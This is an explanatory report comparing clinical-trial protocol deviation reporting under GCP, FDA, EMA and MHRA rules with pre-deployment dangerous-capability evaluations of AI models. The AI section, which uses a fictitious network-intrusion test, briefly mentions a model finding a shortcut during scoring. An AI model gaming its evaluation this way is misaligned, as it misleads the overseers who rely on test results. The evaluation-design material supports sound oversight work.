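# Clinical trial protocol deviation reporting as a template for AI pre-deployment evaluations

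## Who runs a clinical trial, and who tests an AI model before release

A clinical trial is an experiment on people that tests whether a medicine or medical device works and what harm it does. The people who run it follow a written plan, called the protocol, which an independent ethics committee approves before the first participant enrols. Few trials go exactly to plan. For example, a patient may miss a visit, a pharmacy may store tablets too warm, or a doctor may enrol someone over the age limit. Each departure from the protocol is called a protocol deviation. Under Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the international standard for trials on people, trial staff record and assess every deviation and report serious ones to ethics committees and regulators.

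Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models also test them before release. The largest developers check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon, and publish a report of their findings. These tests also have plans, some more detailed than others, and testers can depart from them, so the clinical rules are a possible template for AI testing. How good a template they are depends first on who does what in each setting.

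### A drug trial at twenty hospitals

Suppose a company has developed a tablet for high blood pressure and wants to sell it in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. It plans a trial with 600 people at twenty hospitals across the three countries. Half will take the tablet and half will take a placebo, a dummy tablet that looks the same.

The company starts by writing the protocol. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the current text of the GCP standard, and an appendix to EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) has sixteen headings for a protocol, from the trial's title to its publication policy. Filled in for the blood-pressure trial, the main ones might come to this:

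- Adults aged 18 to 75 with an upper reading between 140 and 179 may join. People with kidney disease may not.
- Each participant takes one tablet every morning for twelve weeks, and avoids a list of other medicines.
- A computer assigns participants to tablet or placebo at random, and neither the participant nor the doctor knows which it is (double-blinding).
- The main result, or primary endpoint, is the change in blood pressure between the first day and week twelve.
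- Nurses take blood at weeks two, four, eight and twelve to check potassium. Above a stated level, the doctor stops the tablets.
- A statistical section explains why the trial needs 600 people, how large a difference would count as success, and what the analysts will do about missing readings.

Under the appendix, a protocol also describes how staff will handle departures from it and commits to describing and justifying any departure from the statistical plan in the final trial report. A protocol can also allow some leeway. If it sets the week-four visit for day 28 "give or take three days", a visit on day 30 is not a departure. In its 2024 draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts associated documents such as the monitoring plan and the statistical analysis plan as part of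 the protocol, and calls it essential that the whole protocol is complete before the study begins.

The company is the trial's sponsor, so it is responsible for starting, managing and financing the trial. It chooses the hospitals, supplies the tablets and has to make sure that everyone follows the protocol. A university can also be a sponsor, and so can a single doctor who both initiates and conducts a trial. That doctor is called a sponsor-investigator and has the duties of both roles.

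At each hospital, one investigator, usually a doctor, is responsible for the trial. The investigator signs the protocol or an equivalent contract, obtains each participant's written consent, sees to their medical care and keeps the records that others can check the data against. The investigator may delegate tasks to nurses and pharmacists but remains responsible for that work. Under the text EMA publishes, the investigator should deviate from the protocol only when necessary to remove an immediate hazard to a participant.

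The company has no staff in Germany, so it hires a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that runs parts of trials for a fee. The CRO's employees do the sponsor's monitoring, the continuing check of sites and data during the trial. They visit the hospitals, compare the reported data with the medical records and manage the database. A written agreement lists the activities that the CRO takes over. The sponsor keeps the rest and remains ultimately responsible for all the activities, including those the CRO takes over. The CRO has to tell the sponsor about incidents that might affect participants' safety or the results. If the CRO sends the blood tests to a laboratory, the sponsor also has to oversee the important parts of that work.

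How closely a sponsor watches a supplier depends on what the supplier handles. In *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data* (Clinical Leader, December 2026), compliance consultant Dawn Wydner imagines a sponsor with two suppliers. One runs the electronic platform that measures the primary endpoint, and the other provides training materials. The sponsor reviews the platform supplier's performance figures monthly and samples its audit trails, the automatic logs of who changed which data and when. It treats the training supplier as low risk.

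An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must document its approval of the trial before anyone can enrol. Under the guideline, the committee should have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside the medical sciences and one from outside the institution. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator may vote. The committee reads the protocol, the consent form, the recruitment advertisements and the plans for paying participants. After approving the trial, it reviews it at intervals that depend on the risk. If the company later wants to admit 80-year-olds, it has to submit a change to the protocol, called an amendment, and wait for the committee's decision. The guideline makes exceptions to this wait for immediate hazards and, where local rules allow, for purely logistical or administrative changes.

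The regulator is the FDA in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the United Kingdom. In the EU, national authorities share the work with EMA. Regulators review the sponsor's application to start the trial, then judge the results when the company asks to sell the tablet. Between these reviews or afterwards, they may inspect the hospitals, the sponsor and the CRO. The sponsor may also commission an audit, a check by people independent of the trial. Inspectors and auditors can see the original records because the hospitals and the CRO agree to this beforehand in their contracts, and the participants agree in the consent form.

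### What gives the rules their force

The E6 guideline was written by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and the drug industry set common technical standards. ICH's six founding members are the FDA, the European Commission, the Japanese health ministry and one drug manufacturers' association from each of the three regions (FDA, Federal Register, 2025). They adopted E6 in May 1996 so that a regulator in one region could accept data from trials in another. ICH integrated an addendum into the text in November 2016. The third revision, E6(R3), which ICH's regulators endorsed in January 2025, has a new structure: a short set of principles, an Annex 1 on how to apply them, and an Annex 2 for less traditional designs, such as trials that take place partly in patients' homes or use routine health records. ICH adopted Annex 2 in June 2026.

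Nearly every sentence in E6 that assigns a duty deliberately uses "should", because E6 is a guideline, not a law. Its legal weight depends on the country. Its legal status in the three markets of the blood-pressure trial is as follows.

| | Binding law | E6(R3) principles and Annex 1 | Annex 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 CFR part 312 (drugs) and part 812 (devices) | Final FDA guidance since 9 September 2025; not binding | Draft guidance; no date announced by early December 2026 |
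| European Union | Regulation 536/2014 | In effect since 23 July 2025 | In effect from 15 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Clinical Trials Regulations 2004, as amended | Principles binding since 28 April 2026; Annex 1 is guidance | No date announced by early December 2026 |

Canada has moved faster on Annex 2 and has applied it since 4 November 2026, according to Clinical Leader.

The FDA announced its final version of the principles and Annex 1 in the Federal Register in September 2025. The document is not binding on the FDA or anyone else, and a sponsor may use another approach that satisfies the law. Annex 2 is not yet final in the United States. The FDA issued it for comment in December 2024 as *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2024), labeled "Not for implementation".

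An American investigator therefore breaks no rule just by ignoring E6, but much of what it recommends is compulsory under Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR), which FDA cites throughout its draft on deviations. Section 312.50 makes the sponsor of a drug trial responsible for monitoring it and ensuring that it follows the protocol. Section 312.60 makes the investigator responsible for protecting the participants. Under section 312.66, the investigator may not change the research without the IRB's approval, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard. Part 812 contains parallel duties for device trials.

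EU Regulation 536/2014 applies directly in every member state. Article 47 requires the sponsor and the investigator to follow the protocol and the principles of good clinical practice, and to take appropriate account of the ICH guideline.

British law goes furthest in adopting the guideline itself. *Clinical trials for medicines* (2026), the MHRA's page of notes on the ICH guidelines, quotes the amended Regulation 28, which bars anyone from conducting a trial or performing a sponsor's functions except in accordance with GCP, including the ICH principles "as amended from time to time". If ICH rewrites the principles, the British duty changes with them. The amended regulations took full effect on 28 April 2026, according to the same page. Sponsors and investigators need only have regard to the annexes, but a sponsor who sets part of an annex aside needs a documented reason wherever that could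 affect compliance with the principles. Where a trial supports an application to sell a medicine, however, MHRA inspectors expect compliance with the annexes too, so the blood-pressure company has little freedom to depart from them.

The duty applies to more than drug companies. The MHRA's inspection guidance, also titled *Clinical trials for medicines*, lists contract research organisations, universities, hospitals, charities, family doctors' practices, laboratories and firms that maintain computer systems for a particular trial among those who must comply. Sponsors must notify the MHRA of serious breaches, and a suspected serious breach can lead to an inspection.

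The company also has a commercial motive, since it is running the trial to sell a tablet and needs regulators to believe the data. FDA reviewers may consider the number and type of deviations when weighing a product's benefits against its risks. If the hospitals enrolled the wrong people or recorded readings badly, the reviewers may conclude that the study was not "adequate and well-controlled", and the company may have paid for a trial it cannot use.

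### Testing an AI model before release

An AI developer trains a model, a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text and other data, and then releases it to customers. Today's leading models answer questions, write programs and operate other software. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before release. Developers run many kinds, mostly to measure how useful the model is. This report covers evaluations of whether the model could do serious harm or help a person do it.

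Each developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, a policy that sets out what the developer looks for in a model and what it will do if it finds it. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ, but each framework covers a few dangerous capabilities, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research. For each capability, the developer describes a threshold and the measures tied to it, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters that block certain requests. A framework seldom includes the details of a single test, which belong in an evaluation protocol, the written plan that fixes the model version, the tasks and the other particulars.

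Suppose that a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network with no human help. (This example is fictitious as well.) The work goes roughly like this:

1. Staff choose a model version. Training produces a series of saved copies, or checkpoints, and because testing takes time the staff may begin on a checkpoint from before training ends. They may also test a copy without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since refusals can hide what the model is able to do.
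2. They fix the tasks and tools. They build forty practice networks, each with a secret file planted in it, and give the model a command line and some standard hacking software. It gets ten attempts at each network, with a set computing budget for each attempt. The practice networks have no connection to the internet, so that an attack cannot spread to real computers.
3. They elicit the capability, that is, they try to draw out the best the model can do. They rewrite the instructions, add tools, let the model learn from failed attempts and perhaps train it further on similar exercises. If they skimp on this, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits.
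4. They score the attempts. Here a small program can check whether the model retrieved the file. Where the test consists of written answers, say on laboratory methods, human experts or a second model do the grading. Someone should also read the logs, in case the model found a shortcut or a practice network was faulty.
5. They compare the result with the threshold. A framework often describes the threshold in words, so somebody has to decide which score corresponds to it. In this case the staff have agreed that entry into more than half of the ten hardest networks counts as crossing the line.
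6. The developer's leadership decides whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or wait.
7. The developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that usually comes out on the day of release. Some run to hundreds of pages.

The developer's own employees can do all seven steps, and for many tests they do. Specialist contractors may help with the second, third and fourth steps by building tasks, trying to provoke harmful behaviour, or supplying biologists and security experts to grade the answers. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and independent evaluators, such as the non-profit research organisation METR, test some models before release by agreement with the developer. They generally bring their own tasks and do their own scoring, but they work on the version the developer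 supplies, with the access and time it allows. They give their findings to the developer and sometimes publish a report. The developer still decides whether to release the model and what the system card says. Legal duties to publish or report any of this are recent and differ from place to place.

A nurse at one of the twenty hospitals might forget the potassium test in week four. The AI developer might move its release date forward, and its staff might then give the model three attempts at each network instead of the planned ten. Who records each deviation, who is told about it, and who would notice if nobody recorded it?

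## What counts as a protocol deviation, and which ones matter

If a nurse forgets a potassium test that the protocol requires in week four, the hospital must record a deviation, regardless of how much the lapse matters. In the EU and the UK, someone must also judge whether the deviation is a "serious breach", which the sponsor must report to the authorities within seven days.

### The two basic definitions

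FDA regulations define neither "protocol deviation" nor "important protocol deviation", and have no system for classifying deviations by type. The FDA acknowledges this in the introduction to its December 2024 draft guidance and adopts ICH's definitions. ICH had asked sponsors since 1996, in its E3 guideline on trial reports, to account for important deviations, and had given examples. It defined the terms only in 2012, in a set of questions and answers known as E3(R1), which the FDA published in the United States as *E3 Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (2013).

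Under E3(R1), a deviation means "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" set out in the protocol. An important deviation is one that "might significantly affect" the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being.

Any departure from the protocol is a deviation, however small. A participant who comes in one day after the visit window closes has deviated, and so has one who forgets a tablet. Whether a deviation is important depends on what it could lead to, so a missed potassium test can be important even if the next result is normal. Deviations also differ in how many people they affect. The FDA's examples include one participant missing a visit, a site storing the medicine at the wrong temperature, and somebody revealing a whole study's treatment assignments too early.

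The FDA still labelled its guidance a draft in August 2026, and its *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the drug guidances up to 20 October 2026. American sponsors therefore have definitions that the FDA recommends but that are not in any regulation.

Companies and hospitals have interpreted the ICH definition differently. In surveys and interviews by TransCelerate, a group of large drug companies, respondents of every kind reported that definitions varied. *Protocol Deviations* (Galuchie, Stewart and Meloni, 2021), written for that group, proposed three tests. The event must actually have happened. It must concern the protocol or a document the protocol refers to, such as a laboratory manual. And it counts whether or not anyone was to blame. A tube of blood breaking on its way to the central laboratory is therefore a deviation, even if nobody at the hospital did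 anything wrong. If a monitor receives her training late, someone should deal with it, but it isn't a protocol deviation.

Galuchie and colleagues worried about both over-reporting and under-reporting. When staff log theoretical problems, the real ones become harder to find, which may delay the discovery of a danger to patients. Leaving out events that were no one's fault makes the study's results less reliable.

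### Amendments, exceptions and emergencies

Once the ethics committee has approved an amendment, staff who still follow the old protocol may be deviating. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline for the notification of serious breaches of Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2023) describes a case in which a hospital used an outdated protocol. The current version required a brain scan to exclude patients whose cancer had spread to the brain, and the hospital enrolled six of its ten patients without one. Staff can also deviate by acting on an amendment too soon. The FDA counts each use of a new procedure before IRB approval as a deviation.

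The FDA's draft treats an exception for one participant as an intentional deviation, even when the sponsor and the IRB agree to it. For example, the blood-pressure trial has an age limit of 75, but a woman of 76 might be admitted after her doctor gets approval from both. The agency wants such exceptions to be rare, because a sponsor can write reasonable flexibility into the protocol from the start.

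The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), an American government committee, had earlier defined deviations differently. Its *Recommendation on Protocol Deviations* treats an exception that the IRB approves beforehand as a change in the research, not a deviation. The exception becomes an intentional deviation only if the doctor goes ahead without approval. The same 76-year-old therefore adds to the trial's deviation count under the FDA's approach but not under SACHRP's.

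SACHRP also describes a participant who calls from a business trip to say that a snowstorm has stranded her and she will miss the next day's visit. Her doctor knows about the deviation in advance but doesn't intend it and can't prevent it. Asking the IRB for permission would make little sense, because the IRB might refuse or might not answer before the visit is due. The doctor can only inform the sponsor and consider whether the missed visit creates a risk that the IRB should know about.

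If a participant's blood pressure collapses, the doctor may give a prohibited drug at once under the exception for immediate hazards. The FDA still considers this permitted departure from the protocol a deviation and expects a report.

### Faults outside the protocol, adverse events and fraud

Each hospital in a trial keeps a delegation log, which lists the tasks each staff member may perform. A missing signature in the log is a good clinical practice (GCP) problem that the hospital should fix, but the FDA does not count it as a protocol deviation because protocols rarely go into that much detail. The FDA warns that counting such faults inflates the number of events that sponsors, IRBs and the agency itself have to read. Galuchie and colleagues used the same example three years earlier, and added that some GCP faults are also important deviations, such as giving a participant an expired product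 or having unqualified staff carry out a key procedure.

An adverse event is any unwelcome medical event in a participant, whether or not the medicine caused it. Trials exist partly to find such events, so even a heart attack is not a deviation if the staff handle and report it as the protocol requires. But a deviation can contribute to an adverse event. If nurses skip a potassium test and the participant then develops a dangerous heart rhythm, the FDA wants the sponsor's report of the event to mention the missing test. The British regulator is stricter about this link. MHRA's *Notification of Serious Breaches of GCP or the trial protocol* (2026) classifies a serious adverse event, such as a death or a hospital stay, as a serious breach if it results from a breach of GCP or the protocol. The European Medicines Agency says only that such an event can be a serious breach.

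Fraud involves deliberate falsification, and it may hide a deviation. In one of the MHRA's cases, monitors noticed unexplained changes to several participants' original records, and the changes made those participants eligible for the trial. An auditor who saw only the final records would have found no eligibility problem. The European Medicines Agency expects sponsors to report every concern about potential fraud as a serious breach. British law requires a report only when the fraud is likely to have a significant effect on participants or on the trial's scientific value, but the MHRA recommends that British sponsors report any suspected fraud, because fraud that does little damage to one trial may have done more damage to others. It cites a hospital employee who forged trial prescriptions and affected several trials with different sponsors.

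### Which deviations are important

In general, the FDA considers a deviation important if it could affect a critical-to-quality factor, which is a feature of the trial that the protection of participants or the reliability of the results depends on. The FDA's examples include the accuracy of certain eligibility checks, the integrity of the randomisation and the correct collection of particular endpoints.

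In the blood-pressure trial, the sponsor's list would probably include the random assignment, the blinding, the potassium tests and the two blood-pressure readings that make up the primary endpoint. A missed potassium test would then be an important deviation, because the doctors use the results to decide who must stop the tablets. If the protocol also required weighing each participant at week eight, but no analysis or safety decision used the weight, a missed weighing would be a deviation but not an important one.

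The FDA gives examples of deviations that it considers important, without claiming that its lists are complete. These are the ones that concern the protection of participants and the assessment of safety:

- The staff skip important laboratory tests or other safety checks, or do not give the product as the protocol specifies.
- A participant receives another treatment that the protocol prohibits and that may increase the risk or confuse the results.
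- The staff fail to obtain informed consent or to meet the FDA's other requirements for protecting participants.
- Someone fails to protect a participant's identifiable health information.
- A participant meets the criteria for stopping the product and continues to receive it.
- A participant receives the wrong treatment, the wrong dose or the wrong implant.
- The staff do not follow the randomisation scheme.

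The FDA names three that may weaken conclusions about effectiveness:

- The site enrols someone in violation of a key eligibility criterion.
- The staff fail to collect data on an important endpoint.
- Someone learns a participant's treatment assignment early, for a reason that the protocol does not allow.

People in the field often describe all other deviations as minor. The FDA's examples are a visit slightly outside its window, a signed consent form with an initial missing from one page, and a skipped procedure with no bearing on safety or an important endpoint. The missing initial is a clerical matter, but failing to obtain any consent would be an important deviation.

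Small deviations can add up, so the FDA asks sponsors to review their types and numbers and reclassify them if necessary. One late visit in the blood-pressure trial is little cause for concern, but if a third of the participants at one hospital came late for the final reading, the primary endpoint data from that hospital would be in doubt.

Galuchie and colleagues would narrow the ICH definition by adding the word "key", so that an important deviation is one that might significantly affect the reliability of key study data. This leaves out errors in measurements that aren't needed for the main conclusions. The FDA kept the ICH wording in its draft, but its emphasis on critical-to-quality factors has much the same effect.

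### Serious breaches in EU and British law

Article 52 of EU Regulation 536/2014 legally defines a serious breach as one "likely to affect to a significant degree" a participant's safety and rights, or the reliability and robustness of the trial's data. The European Medicines Agency reads safety "and" rights as alternatives, so damage to either is enough. Regulation 29A of the British regulations sets the same threshold in slightly different terms, covering participants' safety and their "physical or mental integrity", as well as the trial's "scientific value". The April 2026 amendments did not change the British threshold.

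The European Medicines Agency says that an important deviation is not necessarily a serious breach, "and vice versa". It does not say why, but two differences between the definitions are enough to explain this.

One difference between an important deviation and a serious breach is that an important deviation *might* have a significant effect, while a serious breach is *likely* to. The FDA's list of important deviations includes enrolling a person who fails a key eligibility criterion. But if a hospital mistakenly enrolled one healthy 76-year-old who was over the age limit in a trial of 600 people, she would probably come to no harm and the average result would hardly change.

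The two also differ in which rules have been broken. An important deviation is by definition a departure from the protocol, while a serious breach can also be a breach of the Regulation in the EU or of GCP in the UK. The MHRA describes a case in which it received more than 100 reports of suspected unexpected reactions to medicines over three years, all with incomplete accounts of what had happened. It classed this as a serious breach because it could not properly oversee the medicines' safety. A sponsor could write such reports even if every hospital followed the protocol exactly.

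### Six cases from the MHRA

The MHRA publishes examples of breaches that sponsors have reported to it, with its answer in each case. Six of them are good tests of the definition.

| What happened | Serious breach? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| One participant took medicine that had expired two days earlier | No | A single episode, with no effect on the participant or the trial's scientific value |
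| An entire cohort took the medicine three times a day instead of once | Yes | The error was systematic and persistent, and affected safety or scientific value |
| An investigator failed to report one serious adverse event | Depends | No, if nobody else was put at risk and the failure was not systematic or persistent |
| Medicine was stored outside its temperature range | Depends | Yes, if participants took medicine assessed as unstable and this harmed or could have harmed them |
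| A visit took place on the wrong date | No | A minor and common deviation |
| A site emailed a document to its 11 participants with all their addresses visible | Yes | The MHRA gives no reason |

The expired medicine clearly shows the gap between the two categories, since Galuchie and colleagues name an expired product as a possible important deviation. The MHRA also cites the organisation's detailed corrective plan, which was already in place, as a reason for its "no". The European Medicines Agency includes almost the same case without the plan, relying on the facts that the medicine was still stable, the participant had no adverse events and the incident was isolated.

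That fits the agency's general position that later measures do not undo a breach. In the temperature case, there is no serious breach if a pharmacist finds that a refrigerator has failed and quarantines the medicine, and a qualified person establishes that neither participants nor data are affected. But if participants have already taken unstable medicine, the sponsor still has a serious breach to report even if it replaces the stock and retrains the pharmacy, because those measures come too late to prevent the effect.

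The European Medicines Agency treats systematic or significant mis-dosing as a serious breach whether or not anyone has an adverse reaction, so a cohort given triple doses qualifies even if all its members feel well. An error affecting only one participant can also qualify, as the MHRA decided in another case. The participant should have received the medicine on days 1 and 8, but received it every day from day 1 to day 8 and suffered a severe adverse event.

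Whether an unreported adverse event matters depends on who else was relying on the report. In a dose-escalation study, each group of participants receives a higher dose than the last, and the sponsor decides on each increase after reviewing what happened to the previous group. A missing event could lead the sponsor to raise the dose when it should have stopped. In a large trial of a familiar medicine, one late report might change nothing. Repetition also matters. The MHRA found a serious breach at a site that failed for a year to reduce or stop a medicine when blood test results required it, even though the monitor had pointed out the first two occasions. These failures put several participants at higher risk of blood clots.

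A wrong visit date can be minor or major, so the question is less simple than the MHRA's short answer suggests. The European Medicines Agency says that sponsors need not notify minor date errors, but that major ones, which may affect safety or data, are notifiable. UKCRC's *Protocol Deviations*, guidance for British clinical trials units, similarly classes a late visit as minor if it has no effect on the data or the trial's procedures, and as major if it affects whether the participant receives a trial procedure.

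The email case is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The MHRA also describes a site that sent the CRO a laboratory report showing the participant's name and hospital number. It found no serious breach there because the incident was isolated, but the email was apparently a single mistake as well. The difference may be that the email exposed eleven people instead of one, and to strangers instead of a firm already working on the trial. But a sponsor relying only on Regulation 29A could not be sure of classifying both incidents correctly.

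### Does it depend on who classifies?

The difficulty of telling those two privacy lapses apart suggests that a deviation's class may depend on who assigns it. SACHRP found "wide divergence" among institutions, sponsors, investigators and IRBs over what a deviation is and how to review one. Shah reports in *Protocol Deviations* that organisations used labels such as major, minor and critical differently, so sponsors had trouble comparing patterns of deviations across sites.

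The word "violation" is a good example. In its 1996 guideline, ICH used it for a departure that led to a participant's withdrawal from the study, and in E3(R1) it encourages sponsors to write "deviation" instead. Many still use the older word, with different meanings:

- In *Optimizing pharmacologic treatment for neonatal opioid withdrawal syndrome (OPTimize NOW)*, the protocol of an American trial in newborns, a violation is a major deviation, and the term also covers wilful breaches of the rules that protect participants.
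- In *Efficacy of a needle-free blood collection device (PIVO Pro)*, the protocol of a trial in Australian emergency departments, a violation occurs only when a participant receives the care meant for the other group.
- In *Efficacy and Safety of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis to Control HIV*, a departure must in principle meet more than one of four criteria, among them an effect on the endpoints and being intentional or systematic. An accident that spoiled one participant's main result might therefore not qualify.

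Anyone who added up the "violations" in these three trials would get a meaningless total.

Some variation in how deviations are classified is legitimate. UKCRC points out that a missed assessment may deserve a different class in a Phase I trial, where a medicine is often new to humans, than in a Phase IV trial, which follows a medicine already on the market. ICH also lets sponsors adapt its examples of important deviations to the trial, if they clearly describe substantial changes for the regulator's reviewers. Variation is harder to defend when two people classify the same event in the same trial differently.

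The FDA's draft guidance asks investigators to identify important deviations when they report to the sponsor. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations objected that a single investigator usually cannot see trends across a trial (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders seek clarity, use of international standards in FDA protocol deviations guidance*). For example, a doctor with two late visits at her own hospital cannot know that the other nineteen hospitals have had forty. The association accepted that investigators should contact the sponsor quickly about mistakes in eligibility, endpoints or safety.

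Direct measurements of disagreement are scarce. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which has collected industry figures on deviations, left the split between minor and major ones to future research, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks. In *Discrepancy review*, reviewers compared scientific manuscripts with the plans researchers had registered beforehand and rated each discrepancy as negligible, minor or major. Their agreement was low, and *Discrepancy review* concluded that the method could not reliably assess how severe the discrepancies were, or even whether they were present. The reviewers worked only from documents, though, without access to a trial's staff or records.

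A comparison of inspections by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency is more encouraging. *FDA and EMA mostly align on GCP inspection deficiencies, study finds* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that the two agencies reviewed their decisions on 49 GCP inspections and found that they identified the same types of deficiency, including failures to comply with the protocol. Trained inspectors can evidently agree on the type of deficiency, but that doesn't mean they agree on how much it matters.

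The usual advice is for the sponsor to define the classes of deviation before the trial starts. The FDA says the protocol should specify which types of deviation count as important, though sponsors may update the list as data accumulate. Galuchie and colleagues recommend a deviation assessment plan, which the team writes alongside the protocol. It describes the important deviations, explains how the team will find them and sets thresholds at which lesser deviations become important. Someone other than the person who identified a deviation then confirms its class.

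Under the protocol in *Interactive Acupuncture for Poststroke Dysphagia*, a trial for people who have trouble swallowing after a stroke, major deviations include incorrect allocation, enrolment of a clearly ineligible person and unblinding of the staff who assess the outcome. The researchers must finish classifying deviations before they lock the database for the final analysis. This makes it harder to label a deviation minor based on how it affects the result.

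Listing major deviations in advance cannot remove judgement altogether. The protocol in *Three-arm randomized controlled trial evaluating the effectiveness of the self-assembling peptide P11-4*, a dental trial, lists them in detail, such as a missed measurement of the primary outcome at six months, but it also includes non-compliance that could invalidate the results "in the Investigator's judgement".

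Written criteria may also help less than hoped. In *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, pairs of doctors or research nurses at four centres graded the severity of adverse events in newborns. They agreed exactly on 67 of 120 events (56%) before they had the written scale, and on 76 of another 120 (63%) when they used it. Adverse events are not deviations, and a list of specific errors is easier to apply than a severity scale. But the pairs still disagreed on more than a third of the events with the scale, which is a reason to have a second person confirm each classification.

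## How a deviation is recorded, assessed and reported

On Monday 7 September 2026, a woman in the blood-pressure trial comes to a hospital in Leeds for her week-four visit. (This episode, like the trial, is fictitious.) The nurse counts her leftover tablets. The woman started a bottle of 60 on 10 August, and the protocol allows only one tablet a day, so 32 should be left, but the bottle contains four. Its label reads "one tablet morning and evening", so she has taken twice the intended dose for four weeks. Her potassium is above normal, though still below the level at which the doctor must stop the tablets.

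### The hospital's record

The nurse enters the error in the woman's medical notes and in the hospital's deviation log. A useful entry would cover:

- the participant's trial number, the hospital and the dates of the error
- what the protocol requires and what happened instead
- who discovered the error, and how
- any effect on the participant so far, here the raised potassium
- what the staff did at once, such as correcting the label and booking another blood test
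- whether the deviation is important, and why
- whom the hospital told, and when.

Under E6(R3), as published by EMA, the investigator should document every deviation but needs to explain only the important ones and, where applicable, take measures to prevent them from recurring. Under the 2016 version, the investigator was supposed to explain every deviation. If the woman had merely come a day late, the hospital would still have to record it, but the investigator would no longer have to explain it. The sponsor may also spot a deviation in the data and tell the investigator, who should then review it in the same way.

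The investigator also has to decide what happens to the woman. *Practical Guidelines for Standardised Resolution of Important Protocol Deviations in Clinical Trials*, written for trials in sub-Saharan Africa, bases this decision on whether the participant still consents, whether the product is still safe for her, and whether her samples and data can still help answer the trial's question. The hospital should agree on the action with the sponsor and the ethics committee. The woman wants to continue, and the doctor puts her back on one tablet a day.

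The sponsor decides how quickly hospitals must report a deviation. The FDA recommends that sponsors give investigators a time limit, but its draft leaves the number of days as "x". Real trials have chosen different numbers:

- In *Nutritional management of growth faltering in infants aged under six months*, a trial in Asia and Africa, the sponsor learns of critical and major deviations within 24 hours. Minor ones wait for a monthly review.
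- In *Efficacy of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy in improving pregnancy outcome*, a fertility trial, the limit for major deviations is five working days.
- In *Telehealth Versus In-Person Caregiver-Mediated Behavioral Treatment for Challenging Behaviors in Children*, a trial for children with autism, investigators have seven working days after identifying a deviation, or fourteen after the date of the scheduled activity.

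The choice matters in the EU and the UK because the legal deadline for reporting a serious breach runs from the day the sponsor becomes aware of it, not the day it happened. If the blood-pressure trial gave its hospitals seven working days, the British regulator might first hear about the Leeds tablets sixteen days after the nurse counted them, even if everyone met their deadlines. To prevent such delays, the European Medicines Agency expects sponsors' contracts to require everyone involved to report a possible serious breach immediately. Sponsors should also give investigators a dedicated email address and a telephone number available at all times.

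The Leeds investigator phones the sponsor the same afternoon.

### When do the seven days begin?

On 7 September the sponsor knows of only one participant who has taken too many tablets, and she feels well. She may have been taking placebo. The sponsor could find out by breaking the blinding, but this would be another important deviation unless the protocol allows it. The sponsor's medical staff therefore assume she took the real medicine.

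The sponsor has listed wrong doses among its criteria for important deviations, so it classifies the error as important at once. It is less sure that the error is a serious breach, and asks the hospital's pharmacist to check the other bottles. On Thursday 10 September he reports that all six participants in Leeds received bottles with the same label and have been taking two tablets a day. Because the dosing error is systematic, the sponsor concludes that it is a serious breach.

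The sponsor has seven days to notify the MHRA, so if the clock starts on 10 September, the deadline is 17 September. But an inspector might argue that the sponsor knew enough on 7 September, which would make the deadline 14 September. The MHRA recommends a "pragmatic approach" to when the clock starts, but its inspectors review how sponsors handle notifications and may classify a delay as non-compliance. The sponsor avoids the argument by sending the form on Friday 11 September, before either deadline.

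It does not yet know why the labels were wrong, but it should report the problem without waiting to find out. The MHRA expects a sponsor with "clear and unequivocal evidence" of a serious breach to notify it before or while investigating. The European Medicines Agency expects the same as soon as the sponsor has "reasonable grounds based on evidence", which is a lower threshold. Both regulators accept that a sponsor may need to investigate briefly to tell whether a breach is serious. The European agency does not extend the deadline of seven calendar days to allow for this, while the MHRA expects sponsors to meet the deadline "as closely as possible".

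The first form can therefore be incomplete. The sponsor states what it doesn't know yet and when it expects to know. Each later form for the MHRA repeats all the earlier information and adds new facts, so the inspector needs to read only the latest one.

### Who must tell whom

An American hospital would report the same error by a different route. The table shows the main routes and how binding each rule is. Its sources are the FDA's draft for the United States, the MHRA's guidance for the UK, and Article 52 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) for the EU.

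| Trial and event | Who tells whom | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trial: any deviation | Investigator tells sponsor | Within the sponsor's time limit | FDA recommendation |
| US drug trial: important deviation | Investigator tells ethics committee | When identified, where possible | FDA recommendation |
| US drug trial: intended departure for one participant | Investigator asks sponsor and ethics committee | Beforehand, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard | Law for the committee's approval; recommendation for the sponsor's |
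| US drug trial: protocol change to remove an immediate hazard | Sponsor submits an amendment to the FDA; ethics committee also receives notice | After the change | Law |
| US device trial: emergency departure to protect a participant's life or physical well-being | Investigator tells sponsor and ethics committee | As soon as possible, within 5 working days of the emergency | Law |
| US device trial: other departure from the plan | Investigator asks sponsor, plus the FDA and ethics committee if it may affect scientific soundness or participants' rights, safety or welfare | Beforehand | Law |
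| EU: serious breach | Sponsor tells the member states concerned through the EU portal | Without undue delay, within 7 days of becoming aware | Law |
| UK: serious breach | Sponsor tells the MHRA in writing | Within 7 days of becoming aware | Law |

British sponsors also have to tell the research ethics committee about a serious breach, under the rules of the Health Research Authority, which oversees those committees.

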